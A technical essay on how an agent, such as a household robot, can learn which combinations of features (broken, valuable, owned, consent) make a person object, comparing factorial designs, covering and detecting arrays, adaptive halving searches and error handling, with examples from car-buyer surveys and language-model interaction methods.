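Suppose 200 people each judge 10 vignettes, in which each of ten features is present half the time. That gives 2,000 answers across 1,024 possible cases, or about two per case. But any three features have only eight combinations, so each combination appears in about 250 vignettes. That is enough to estimate how many people object to a broken, valuable, owned vase, averaged over the other features. It isn't enough to recover an individual's rule, since each person has a (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, chance of never seeing those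 three features together.

Researchers often summarize such surveys by each feature's average effect, which can hide differences in how people respond. If everyone follows the vase rule, breakage raises the objection rate from 0 to 25%. The increase is the same if a quarter of the population objects to all breakage and everyone else objects to nothing. But everyone in the first population objects to the broken, valuable, owned vase, while only a quarter of the second does. The average effect can also be zero when everyone cares about a feature. If half the respondents object to a repaired pot and half object to an unrepaired one, "glued" will appear to have no effect.

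The average depends on the mix of vignettes as well. Under the vase rule, with features chosen independently, the effect of breakage equals

(share of vignettes with a valuable vase) × (share with an owned one).

This is ½ × ½ = 0.25 in the survey above. If a designer made 10% of the vases valuable and 90% owned for realism, it would fall to 0.09 even if nobody's views changed. *Multi-Factor Experiments* explains that in a model without an interaction, each coefficient is an average of this kind. That may be acceptable if the features are as common in the experiment as in the world and the researcher wants the average, but an agent about to break a particular vase needs the figure for vases like that one.

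Surveys can also use a reduced set of combinations. *Emotional expression in music* describes an experiment on how seven musical cues affect the emotion that listeners hear. Testing every combination would have required 14,400 pieces of music, so the researchers used an algorithm to choose a smaller set in which each value of a cue, and each pair of values, appeared about equally often. The algorithm selects the cases that give the most precise estimates for a model the researchers have specified. If that model contains no three-way interactions, the selected cases may not be enough to separate those interactions from other effects. A designer who suspects that three features matter in combination therefore has to include that interaction in the model before running the algorithm.

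Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, treat the choice between complete and reduced sets as a matter of managing resources, in which the investigator balances scientific aims against economy. Whether a reduced set is economical depends on what is expensive. When N answers are spread evenly over a balanced set, a feature's effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 answers each, and its standard error is about

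2σ / √N,

where σ is the spread of the individual answers. The number of different cases doesn't appear in this formula. Halving the set reduces the work of preparing cases, but the survey still needs as many answers as before.

If a filmed case costs £20 to make, each answer costs £1, and the survey needs 800 answers, the survey costs £1,440 with 32 cases and £1,120 with 16. If a computer writes the cases from a template for almost nothing, the reduced set saves almost nothing and still causes aliasing, so random vignettes drawn from the full set are the better choice. But if a single owner answers each question once, each case removed leaves them one fewer question to answer.

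### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem. They want to try every small combination of settings, but they don't need to estimate average effects, because one crash is enough to reveal a fault. They use covering arrays of strength t, in which every combination of values of any t features appears at least once. A balanced set, or orthogonal array, must contain each of those combinations the same number of times. NIST (2019) points out that a balanced set of a given kind may not exist, whereas a covering array always does and never needs to be larger than a balanced one.

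*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a method for constructing covering arrays of strength 2. For ten features, it produces six cases, the fewest possible.

| Case | Features present |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each of the ten features is present in a different set of three of the last five cases, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, so any two features are present together in at least one case. Because the sets differ, each feature is also present somewhere without the other. Both are absent in case 1.

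Six questions are few for ten features, but strength 2 doesn't guarantee that every group of three features appears together in some case. Features 1 and 6 are present together only in case 2, which lacks feature 10. If those three are "broken", "valuable" and "owned", a person who objects only when all three are present answers "fine" to all six questions. The six cases miss 30 of the 120 possible groups of three in this way.

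The smallest array of strength 3 has 12 cases, and the smallest of strength 4 has 24. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, prints a strength 3 array with 13 cases.

| Case | Features present |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | all ten |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6, 9 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 |
| 9 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
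| 10 | 3, 4, 7, 10 |
| 11 | 2, 4, 5, 8 |
| 12 | 1, 8, 9, 10 |
| 13 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 10 |

For any three features, this table contains all eight combinations of present and absent. If features 1, 2 and 3 are "broken", "valuable" and "owned", a person with the vase rule objects to cases 2 and 3.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because case 2 has every feature present. Under a monotone rule, asking about it alone would have revealed that some objection exists. The other 12 cases help to find objections that depend on a feature's absence and to narrow down the cause.

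An exception can cause a strength-3 array to miss an objection. Suppose feature 10 is the owner's consent, which removes the objection. Only cases 2 and 3 have a broken, valuable, owned vase, and the owner has consented in both, so the person answers "fine" to all 13 questions. The array includes every triple of values, as guaranteed, but this objection depends on four values (broken, valuable, owned and no consent). Guaranteeing that all four appear together requires strength 4.

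Rewording "consent" as "no consent" fixes the problem here too. Case 2 then becomes the broken heirloom whose owner hasn't agreed to anything, and the person objects to it.

Designers don't have to construct these arrays themselves. According to Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, NIST's library contains 21,964 of them, although some are substantially larger than the smallest known. Mathematicians are still working on the hard problem of finding the smallest possible array, as *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) describes, but the difference between 12 and 13 questions hardly matters when a person is answering them.

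The 12-run Plackett–Burman design is a well-known set of 12 cases that is both balanced and covering. Each of the four combinations of any two features appears three times, and each of the eight combinations of any three features appears once or twice. The design can take up to 11 features, and Gunter uses it to screen six. But Gunter warns that designs with very few cases can mislead, and the vase rule shows how. Suppose the person objects to just one of the 12 cases. Each feature is present in six cases, so a feature present in the objectionable case appears to raise the objection rate by 1/6, and a feature absent from it appears to lower the rate by 1/6. "Visitors in the house" will therefore look exactly as influential as "broken".

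### Working out which combination caused the objection

When a person objects to a case with five features, the cause could be any one of those features, any pair of them, or a larger combination. The cases the person accepts rule out some of these. In Colbourn's array, the person with the vase rule and no exceptions objected to cases 2 and 3. Case 3 contains features 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and every pair of these also appears in some case the person accepted. For example, features 1 and 2 are both in case 8, so that pair can't be the cause.

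The 13 answers are not enough to tell every triple apart, however. Ten triples, all drawn from the same five features, appear only in cases 2 and 3, so an objection to features 1, 2 and 3 together produces the same 13 answers as an objection to features 2, 5 and 10. A larger group, 40 of the 120 triples, appears only in case 2, and objections to any of these 40 also produce identical answers.

Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary studied this problem in *Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (2008). For any combination of values T, let ρ(T) be the set of cases that contain T. If T alone causes the objection, the person will object to exactly the cases in ρ(T). In a locating array, no two combinations of the chosen size have the same ρ, so the pattern of objections identifies the cause. Colbourn's 13 cases aren't a locating array for triples, because ten triples have the same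 ρ, {2, 3}.

A detecting array meets a stricter condition. If T and T′ are different combinations of that size, ρ(T′) is never contained in ρ(T). Every combination that isn't the cause of the objection then appears in at least one case the person accepts. The designer crosses out every combination that appears in an accepted case, and the one left is the cause. With an array that is only locating, several combinations can be left. Suppose T appears in cases 2 and 3, and T′ only in case 2. If the person objects to both cases, T′ isn't crossed out, and the designer has to reason that T′ alone wouldn't explain the objection to case 3.

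Both definitions extend to several causes at once if the designer sets a limit on how many there can be. For example, if a person objects to both broken heirlooms and shards in a walkway, the array must be designed for two causes.

An ordinary covering array of strength t + 1 can serve as a detecting array for a single cause made of t values. Suppose T is the cause and T′ is another combination of the same size. T must include some value that T′ doesn't, say "owned". If T′ contains the opposite value, "not owned", then no case containing T′ can contain T, so the person accepts every such case. Otherwise, add "not owned" to T′. Some case in the array contains all t + 1 of these values, and the person accepts it because it lacks "owned". Either way, the person accepts a case containing T′, so T′ isn't the cause.

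The 24 cases of a strength-4 array for ten features will identify any single conjunction of size three. They will also reveal an objection to three features with one exception, but won't always identify the four values responsible. Always identifying them requires a strength-5 array, and Lawrence and colleagues could report only that the smallest has between 48 and 56 cases. It often takes fewer questions to reveal an objection with a weaker array and then isolate its cause with follow-ups.

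Elimination relies on accurate answers. In Colbourn's array, one careless "fine" to case 3 would wrongly rule out the combination behind the objection, whereas in the full factorial set any three features are present together in 128 of the 1,024 cases. A designer who expects mistakes needs to repeat questions or use a set that includes each combination in more cases.

### Choosing a set for the household robot

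For a few features, the full factorial set is usually the best choice. It requires no assumptions about how many features an objection depends on or whether it has exceptions, and a designer can read the rule directly from the answers. Fractional sets suit surveys in which each case takes a lot of work to prepare and the designer wants average effects, but their resolution must be high enough to separate the suspected interactions. When written cases are easy to produce and there are many respondents, random vignettes avoid fixed aliasing. Covering arrays suit a long list of features and one person who answers consistently. They are especially useful when some combinations are impossible, because they don't have to be balanced.

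The household robot's six features allow 36 possible cases. The cases are easier to arrange if the designer merges ownership with consent, as before, and breakage with shards in the hall. Each merged feature has three values, and "valuable" and "toddler at home" still have two each, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cases.

A parent might put up with 36 questions, but 18 are enough for strength 3. For each combination of breakage and ownership, the robot asks about two of the four possible cases, as follows.

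| | Rubbish | Grandmother's | Grandmother's, with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | matched | mixed | mixed |
| In pieces, hall clear | mixed | matched | mixed |
| In pieces, some in the hall | mixed | mixed | matched |

"Matched" means asking about a valuable vase with the toddler at home and a cheap one with the toddler away. "Mixed" means asking about a valuable vase with the toddler away and a cheap one with the toddler at home. Every row and column contains both kinds, so for any three of the four remaining features, every combination appears. No smaller set could include them all, because breakage, ownership and value alone have 18 combinations.

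Merging also made the exception easier to find. "Broken, valuable and owned, without consent" depended on four of the original features but now depends on only three, so strength 3 guarantees that it appears.

If the parent's stated rule is right, the parent objects to five of the 18 cases. One is the grandmother's £500 vase in pieces, with the hall clear and the toddler at home. The set doesn't include the same breakage with the toddler away, so the answers don't show whether the toddler is part of the reason. Starting case A on the preparation sheet is the missing case, and adding it as a nineteenth question would show this.

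## Choosing each question from the last answer

A set of questions fixed in advance has to allow for every rule the person might hold. In adaptive questioning, the agent chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so it can focus on the rules that still fit them.

The agent first finds a case the person objects to. It then removes features from that case until a single conjunction is left, and finally looks for other conjunctions. Suppose for now that the person's rule is monotone and that every answer is correct.

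### Finding an objectionable case

Under a monotone rule, the agent can start with the case that has every feature present, which the person accepts only if no combination of features is objectionable. If the rule might have exceptions, a past complaint is a safer start, because the person has already objected to what happened. Without a complaint, the agent can search for an objection, for example by working through a covering array.

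A complaint also makes the later questions easier to answer. Abasi and colleagues studied this kind of search partly because chemists use it, mixing many chemicals in one test tube to see whether any of them react. Hardly anyone can picture a broken vase with 32 features, even though a tube can hold 32 chemicals. If the agent starts from a real incident, it can ask, "Would you still have minded if the vase had been cheap and the hall had been clear?"

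### Removing features and leaving them out

The walkway rule considered earlier was (broken AND valuable AND owned) OR (broken AND shards in a walkway). Removing one feature at a time, and restoring each before removing the next, revealed only "broken", which both conjunctions share. The agent does better if it leaves a feature out whenever the person still objects without it.

| Question | Features present | Verdict | What the agent does next |
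|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken, valuable, owned, shards | object | removes "broken" |
| 2 | valuable, owned | fine | puts "broken" back and removes "valuable" |
| 3 | broken, owned, shards | object | leaves "valuable" out and removes "owned" |
| 4 | broken, shards | object | leaves "owned" out and removes "shards" |
| 5 | broken | fine | puts "shards" back and stops |

(The second question leaves out the shards too, because an intact vase has none.)

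The agent has found a complete conjunction, "broken AND shards in a walkway". This method always works under a monotone rule, because if removing a feature from a case ends the objection, removing it from any smaller case also leaves no objection. The agent therefore never has to test that feature again. The conjunction it finds depends on the order in which it removes features. If it had removed the shards before "valuable", it would have found the conjunction about the fine vase.

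With 64 features, this method takes 64 removals. Abasi and colleagues speed it up with a procedure called Find-Term, which removes features in groups. Find-Term needs a limit r on the number of features in a conjunction.

The agent divides the features that are present into 2r groups of nearly equal size and removes one group at a time. If the person still objects, the group stays out. If not, the agent puts it back. A group goes back only if every conjunction still present has a feature in it. Since a conjunction has at most r features, at most r of the 2r groups can go back, and each round of questions removes about half of the features or more. Once only 2r features are left, the agent removes them singly. For n features, the whole procedure takes about

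2r log₂(n/2r) + 2r

questions. With 64 features and conjunctions of at most three, that is about 26. Groups must contain whole features, so the true maximum is 30.

### Halving 64 features

A halving search doesn't need a limit on the size of the conjunction. The agent numbers the features and imagines adding them in order. The person accepts the case with no features and objects to the case with all 64, so the objection must begin when one of them is added. Suppose "broken" is feature 12, "valuable" is 37 and "owned" is 50.

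| Features present | Verdict | Where the objection must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | fine | 33 to 64 |
| 1 to 48 | fine | 49 to 64 |
| 1 to 56 | object | 49 to 56 |
| 1 to 52 | object | 49 to 52 |
| 1 to 50 | object | 49 or 50 |
| 1 to 49 | fine | 50 |

Six answers show that feature 50 completes a conjunction. The agent drops features 51 to 64, keeps 50 present, and searches the first 49 features the same way. It finds feature 37 after five more questions. It then keeps both 37 and 50 present and finds feature 12 after another five. A last question about 12, 37 and 50 alone confirms that these three features are enough for the person to object.

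The search takes 18 questions, including the one about the full case. It would take at most 20 for any three features, because each of the three searches needs no more than six. There are 41,664 possible sets of three, so no method using yes-or-no questions could be guaranteed to finish in fewer than 16.

### Looking for another conjunction

The person may have other reasons to object. To look for one, Abasi and colleagues switch off one feature from each conjunction already found and leave all other features on. None of the known conjunctions can then hold, so any objection must come from a new conjunction.

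In the walkway example, the agent knows about "broken AND shards in a walkway". It has already been told "fine" for the case without the breakage, so the only feature left to remove is the shards in the walkway.

| Question | Features present | Verdict | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | broken, valuable, owned | object | there is another conjunction |
| 7 | broken, owned | fine | the new conjunction includes "valuable" |
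| 8 | broken, valuable | fine | the new conjunction includes "owned" |

The agent knows from question 2 that "broken" also belongs to this conjunction. It now has two conjunctions and must look for a third by switching off one feature from each. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to choose the two features, but its earlier answers already cover all six, and all are "fine". The agent has recovered the whole rule using 8 of the 12 possible cases.

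This search can't miss a conjunction if the agent tries every choice. An unlisted conjunction must lack at least one feature from each listed one, because otherwise it would contain a listed conjunction and add nothing to the rule. When the agent switches off exactly those missing features, the unlisted conjunction is still complete, so the person objects.

The agent doesn't know which features to switch off. Suppose it has found "a AND b AND c" and "d AND e AND f", and the person also objects to "a AND b AND d AND e". That objection appears on its own only when the agent switches off c and f. The other eight ways of switching off one feature from each known conjunction all remove something the new objection needs. Every feature of one known conjunction has to be tried with every feature of the others, so after k separate conjunctions of size three there are 3ᵏ cases to try, which is 9 after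 two and 81 after four.

Abasi and colleagues can often reduce this number by preparing a set of cases in which, for any few features and any r others, at least one case lacks the first group and has all of the second. The set is like a covering array that guarantees only this kind of combination. They also show that a set of randomly chosen cases meets this requirement with high probability.

Adaptive questions can also be asked in batches. Abasi and Bshouty (2018), in *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries*, studied rules made of m conjunctions of size two, where the questioner knows m. If the questioner writes all the questions in advance, the number needed grows in proportion to m² log n, even if a small chance of error is acceptable. With three rounds of questions, each written after the answers to the previous round, it grows in proportion to m log n. These results describe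 growth for large problems, not the length of a household survey, but they suggest that a designer could get much of the benefit of adaptive questioning from three questionnaires.

### Choosing the most informative question

A halving search splits the features in half, but this doesn't split the possible sets of relevant features evenly. When the agent asks about the first 32 of 64 features, the person objects only if all three relevant features are among them. This is true of 4,960 of the 41,664 possible sets, or 12%, so "fine" is much more likely than an objection, and the agent learns little from it. If the agent instead removed 13 features and asked about the other 51, the person would still object for 20,825 of the sets, almost exactly half. Find-Term's first groups, of 10 or 11 features, are close to this size.

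Dzyabura and Hauser (2011), in *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, turned this idea into a general method. They wanted to know how people decide which cars to consider buying. In their basic model, a buyer considers a car only if all its "aspects", such as "Toyota" or "hybrid", are acceptable to them. An agent can use the same method to find a single conjunction behind an objection by replacing "consider" with "object".

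The method keeps a probability pⱼ that the buyer finds aspect j acceptable. It measures the remaining uncertainty in bits by the entropy

H = −Σ [pⱼ log₂ pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) log₂(1 − pⱼ)].

For each car that the next question could be about, the method calculates how likely each answer is and what H would be after that answer. It then chooses the car with the lowest expected H.

Suppose a robot knows that someone objects to a broken, valuable, owned vase, and thinks each feature has an even chance of being necessary for the objection. It starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. Asking about a vase with one feature removed leaves 2 bits, whatever the answer. If it asks about removing two, there is a one-in-four chance that the person still objects, which leaves 1 bit. Otherwise the person says "fine", and the robot can't tell which of the two features mattered. The expected remaining uncertainty is about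 2.2 bits, so removing one feature is the better question.

#### Tests with simulated buyers

Dzyabura and Hauser first simulated 1,000 buyers with 16 aspects, which allow 65,536 rules. Each buyer began by describing one car they would consider, which settled four aspects. Settling the other 12 required at least 12 yes-or-no answers, and the adaptive method took about 13 on average.

The researchers compared adaptive questions with questions about cars from a balanced design, cars chosen at random, and cars chosen in proportion to their market share. Nine adaptive questions resolved about 76% of the uncertainty, as much as all 32 questions in the balanced design. Random questions took 40 to reach the same level. Market-share questions took 30 even when the buyer had first described an acceptable car, so most of the advantage came from choosing the later questions well.

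#### Tests with real buyers

The real survey was larger. An American car manufacturer let Dzyabura and Hauser test the method with 872 people, using 53 aspects: 21 brands, 9 body styles, 7 prices, and various levels of engine power, engine type, fuel efficiency, quality and crash safety. These aspects allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible rules of this kind. To choose each question in under a second, the program tracked 53 separate probabilities instead of one for each rule, and compared only the 1,000 cars whose answers were hardest to predict.

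Each person described an acceptable car and then judged 29 others. The adaptive method chose about half of these, and the rest came from the 50 best-selling vehicles in proportion to market share. Dzyabura and Hauser then tested the predictions on another 29 cars, which people judged after a task to clear their memory. The error score below measures how far the predictions were from people's judgments, and 0 is a perfect prediction.

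| Questions used | Model fitted | Error score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | conjunctive | 0.475 | 84.8% |
| Market share | conjunctive | 0.512 | 82.7% |
| Adaptive | additive | 0.537 | 59.4% |
| Market share | additive | 0.512 | 80.6% |
| None | "consider no cars" | 0.565 | 82.0% |

Adaptive questions were significantly better than market-share questions for finding conjunctive rules, but neither set came close to perfect prediction. About 15 adaptive answers reduced the error score by 16% compared with assuming that people would consider nothing, and a similar number of market-share answers reduced it by 9%. When the questions ended, the program predicted for 99% of people that a thirtieth question would still be substantially informative. The program also used the manufacturer's data on which brands people tend to consider together, and a household robot may have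 no similar data.

In the third row, an additive model did much worse with answers to the adaptive questions than with answers about ordinary popular cars. Questions that suit a search for conjunctions can work badly for fitting a weighted sum, so the designer of an agent that learns penalties should choose the form of the penalty before choosing the questions.

### People with more than one conjunction

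Once Dzyabura and Hauser have finished with the first conjunction, they look for a second by asking the person to describe another acceptable car that differs from the earlier ones. If the person can't, the search ends. This is simpler than trying every choice of features to switch off. The earlier advice to ask an owner for a second case that is bad for a different reason uses the same idea.

In simulations with two conjunctions, this approach resolved 80% of the uncertainty after 32 questions, compared with 34.5% for random questions. But those conjunctions shared no features, while the two in the walkway rule both include "broken". People may find it harder to think of a second example when it resembles the first.

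Marketing researchers call a rule with several conjunctions a disjunction of conjunctions. In *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies*, Dzyabura (2012) describes interviews with 38 people about which cars they would consider. One person wanted good styling, plenty of room and excellent mileage, but would also consider a "hotrod", which usually has little room and poor mileage.

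Such people seem to be a minority. In a study of handheld satellite navigation devices, one method of fitting the rules assigned two conjunctions to only 7.1% of respondents and one to everyone else. That method penalized extra conjunctions, so it may have missed some. In the car survey, fitting a second conjunction made the predictions slightly worse, although Dzyabura and Hauser had not collected those answers with a second conjunction in mind.

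These findings are about what people accept. As with the phone buyers' e-mails, requiring several features at once amounts to having several objections that each depend on one feature. We can therefore learn little from the findings about how many conjunctions lie behind someone's objections to broken vases.

### When an answer is wrong

A halving search never returns to a possibility it has ruled out, so one wrong answer can lead it to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that in the 64-feature search, the person says "fine" by mistake when asked about features 1 to 56 together. The agent then searches features 57 to 64 for one that the objection depends on, and three truthful answers lead it to feature 57. It then keeps 57 present, finds 50, 37 and 12 as before, and concludes that the person objects only when all four are present. If feature 57 is "visitors in the house", the robot will put no penalty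 on smashing somebody's heirloom when there are no visitors.

The agent can catch this mistake by removing each of the four features from the finished conjunction, one at a time. The person still objects when there are no visitors, so the presence of visitors doesn't belong in the conjunction.

If the person objects by mistake to features 1 to 32, the agent discards features 37 and 50, which the real objection depends on, so every later answer is "fine". After a long run of "fine", the agent should repeat the last question that drew an objection.

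Mistakes are common enough to matter. In the car survey, some cars came up twice, and people gave the same answer 90.5% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, about 5% of answers are wrong, since two answers would then disagree with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance that 20 answers are all correct is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

#### Repeating questions

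The agent could ask every question twice, and a third time if the answers disagree. The majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

which raises the chance of getting through 20 steps without an error to about 86%. It also raises the number of questions from 20 to about 42.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it, and someone who has misunderstood "owned" will probably misunderstand it again. Rewording the question helps with both problems, but it makes an already tedious interview more demanding.

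#### Updating probabilities

With Bayesian updating, the agent doesn't discard a rule when an answer contradicts it. It gives each rule a probability and revises it after every answer:

P(rule | answer) ∝ P(answer | rule) × P(rule).

If 5% of answers are wrong, the agent multiplies a rule's probability by 0.95 when the answer agrees with the rule and by 0.05 when it doesn't, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. One wrong answer therefore makes the true rule 19 times less likely relative to a rule that fits the answer. A later correct answer that contradicts the other rule reverses this change, and a second such answer makes the true rule the more likely of the two.

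Updating the probability of each rule after every answer usually takes fewer questions than repeating them all, because the agent can return to a doubtful point without checking answers that no longer matter. It can also test the same point with a new question, so that people don't just repeat an answer they remember. But the agent needs an estimate of the error rate, initial probabilities for the rules, and enough computing power to update them between questions.

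Buyers' errors sharply reduce how much uncertainty adaptive questions resolve. In Dzyabura and Hauser's simulations, 13 adaptive questions resolved all the uncertainty when buyers made no mistakes, but only 55.5% when buyers wrongly rejected 5% of acceptable cars and sometimes accepted unacceptable ones. Even with these errors, the adaptive method still needed only 11 questions to match 32 from the balanced design.

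The error rate has to be chosen before the answers arrive. For the real survey, Dzyabura and Hauser set it at 1% in each direction, which looks too low given how often people contradicted themselves. At 1%, a wrong answer counts against the true rule by a factor of 99, compared with 19 at 5%, so the agent needs more evidence to recover.

With one owner and a short search, a reasonable compromise is to run the search once and use the spare questions to check the result. Checking a conjunction of three features takes four questions, one with all three features and one with each feature removed in turn. Repeating those four in different words helps catch errors in the rule the agent is about to use, which matters more than catching errors in the individual steps that led to it.

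### What exceptions break

Exceptions undermine the reason for leaving features out. Under a monotone rule, a feature that the agent has found necessary stays necessary as the agent removes others. If one of the removed features is an exception, that feature may no longer be necessary, even if every answer is correct.

Take the parent who answers the household robot's questions. Suppose the parent's rule is

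(broken AND valuable AND owned AND NOT consent) OR (broken AND shards in a walkway AND toddler at home).

The robot starts with all six features present. The grandmother has agreed to lose the vase, but the parent objects because of the shards and the toddler. The robot then tries removing features, and leaves a feature out if the parent still objects without it.

| Feature removed | Verdict | What the robot does |
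|---|---|---|
| toddler at home | fine | puts it back |
| consent | object | leaves it out |
| shards in a walkway | object | leaves it out |
| broken | fine | puts it back |
| valuable | fine | puts it back |
| owned | fine | puts it back |

The robot concludes that the parent objects to "broken AND valuable AND owned AND toddler at home". The toddler's presence was necessary at first, because consent had removed the other objection. Once the robot took the consent away, the parent had another reason to object, so the toddler's presence no longer mattered. But the robot had already decided to keep that feature, so it will smash the grandmother's £500 vase without a penalty whenever the toddler is away.

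The final check again exposes the error, because the parent still objects when the robot removes the toddler from its supposed conjunction. This could not happen if the rule were monotone and all the answers were correct, so the robot has learned that either an answer was wrong or the rule has an exception.

To find the exception, the robot must add features to an objectionable case, but it can use halving here too. With 64 features and a conjunction of three, it first adds the other 61 all at once. If the person now says "fine", at least one of them is an exception, and about six more questions will find a feature whose addition ends the objection. If the person still objects, there may still be exceptions. In the household example, adding everything to the broken heirloom brings in the shards and the toddler as well as the consent, so the parent still objects. The robot would have to add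 consent without them.

A designer can also allow for exceptions from the start. In Dzyabura's study of navigation devices, a conjunction could include the absence of a feature, as in "black-and-white screen AND NOT the highest price". With 16 two-valued features, this raises the number of conjunctions of up to four features from 2,516 to 34,112. The larger set takes much more computation, but it is less than 16 times as large, so an ideal series of yes-or-no questions, each halving the set, would need only about four more answers.

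### Borrowing from searches in language models

Recent methods find combinations among far more features by questioning language models instead of people. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) study which words in a text jointly affect a model's output. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns praise into criticism. Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", but miss that the two words work together as a double negative.

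SPEX hides many selections of words and records how the output changes. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that most involve few words, so it can search texts of about 1,000 words without listing every combination. The selections follow an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy lines. Each important interaction leaves a distinctive pattern of changes, which SPEX decodes to identify the words involved.

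This takes around 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 features and interactions of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold. It hides words at random, fits a set of decision trees to the outputs, and finds the interactions from the trees. Even then, the smallest number of runs in its main tests would be 768 for a text with 64 features, which is more questions than an owner will answer about a vase.

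A language model's outputs are also more informative than a person's yes-or-no answers. SPEX and ProxySPEX use numerical outputs, such as the model's score for positive sentiment, which can shift slightly when only part of a combination is present. If a person says "fine" to a broken, ownerless vase, the answer doesn't show whether part of an objectionable combination is present. Asking for a rating might show this, but only if the person already objects slightly.

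ProxySPEX saves runs by assuming that larger interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features. In tests on film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues took the strongest interactions and removed one feature from each. More than 80% of the time, the smaller combination was also among the strongest. The vase rule fits this pattern, even though no single feature or pair draws an objection, because Butler and colleagues measure effects averaged over many random cases. The full factorial set showed that, measured this way, the three features and their pairs have effects as large as the full combination.

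The assumption can therefore help with people too, as long as the questions vary many features together. But a single respondent would have to answer many such questions. Under the vase rule, each feature has an average effect of ¼, and an effect of that size takes about 60 random cases to reach three standard errors. Starting from a complaint and removing features would have found the whole conjunction in about 20 questions. Butler and colleagues also found that their trees do worse when large interactions occur without the smaller ones.

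It would be better to fit the trees to answers from many earlier respondents and use them to choose which combinations to ask a new person about. Dzyabura and Hauser tried something similar, setting each person's initial probabilities from people who had described similar cars. In simulation, this resolved 17.8% more uncertainty. With the real buyers, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because the manufacturer's own estimates were already good.

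SPEX's error-correcting code is another way to deal with wrong answers. It uses different questions whose answers overlap, rather than simply repeating each question, so the other answers can make up for a wrong one. An agent can do the same on a small scale by testing "owned" with a vase in one question and a lamp in another, provided it has reason to think the owner applies the same rule to both.

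The methods for questioning people are ahead of SPEX in choosing each question from the last answer. SPEX fixes all its selections in advance. Kang and colleagues warn that it may still need too many runs for many uses, and they name adaptive selection as a way to reduce the number.

Both teams also acknowledge that people find the resulting interactions hard to understand, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the same criticism of SPEX. This is partly because SPEX describes a model's behaviour with terms that depend on whether an odd or even number of features is present. In that form, a single "AND" combination of three features becomes eight terms. Kang and colleagues note that a program can convert these terms back into "AND" combinations. An agent that questions people should make this conversion before it reports what it has learned, because an owner can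 confirm or correct "you mind if it's broken, valuable and somebody's" but would struggle to do the same with eight coefficients.

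## How the number of questions grows

An adaptive search can find one conjunction of three features out of 64 with 18 questions, while a full factorial set for only 20 features has 1,048,576 cases. The number of questions depends much more on how many features a person can take in at once, how many separate objections they have, whether those objections have exceptions, and how often they answer the same question differently than on the number of features alone.

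### Counting the possible rules

Suppose a person has one objection, which rests on at most three of 20 features. The number of ways to choose k features from n is

C(n, k) = n! / [k! (n − k)!].

This gives 20 conjunctions of size one, 190 of size two and 1,140 of size three, or 1,350 altogether. Allowing size four adds 4,845, for a total of 6,195.

N yes-or-no answers can come out in 2ᴺ ways, so N questions can tell apart at most 2ᴺ rules. There are 1,350 conjunctions of up to three features, which is between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, so 11 questions could in principle single one out. For 6,195 conjunctions, the number is 13. Abasi and colleagues prove that a randomized method that is right three quarters of the time reduces this lower limit by only one question.

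D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, extended the count to rules with up to s conjunctions of up to k features each. When the list of n features is long, the minimum is about

s × k × log₂ n

questions. They also give an adaptive method that gets close to this minimum as the list grows. It finds one relevant feature at a time by halving, then checks which groups of relevant features are enough to draw an objection. The number of these checks doesn't depend on n, so doubling the list adds only about s × k questions. For one conjunction of up to three features, going from 20 features to 40 raises the minimum from 11 questions to 14.

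When the list is short, the checks can outnumber the halving questions. Two conjunctions of three features each, with no features in common, have six relevant features, which form 41 groups of one to three features.

The number of questions needed can be large if a person may have any number of conjunctions. Any collection of triples is a possible monotone rule, so 20 features allow 2¹¹⁴⁰ rules made of triples alone. A method that can identify any of these rules needs at least 1,140 questions. For conjunctions of ten features, the minimum is 184,756.

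### When a question can mention only a few features

The halving search begins with a case in which all 20 features are present, which few people could picture. Suppose instead that a question can include at most m features, and everything else stays as it is in a harmless starting case.

If the person says "fine" to a case with m features present, that answer rules out the C(m, k) conjunctions of size k that the case contains. To be certain of drawing an objection, the agent has to cover all C(n, k) of them, so it needs at least

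C(n, k) / C(m, k)

questions. For 20 features, conjunctions of size three and six features per question, this is 1,140 / 20 = 57.

| Features a question can present | Minimum for size two | Minimum for size three | Minimum for size four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 285 | 4,845 |
| 6 | 13 | 57 | 323 |
| 8 | 7 | 21 | 70 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 24 |

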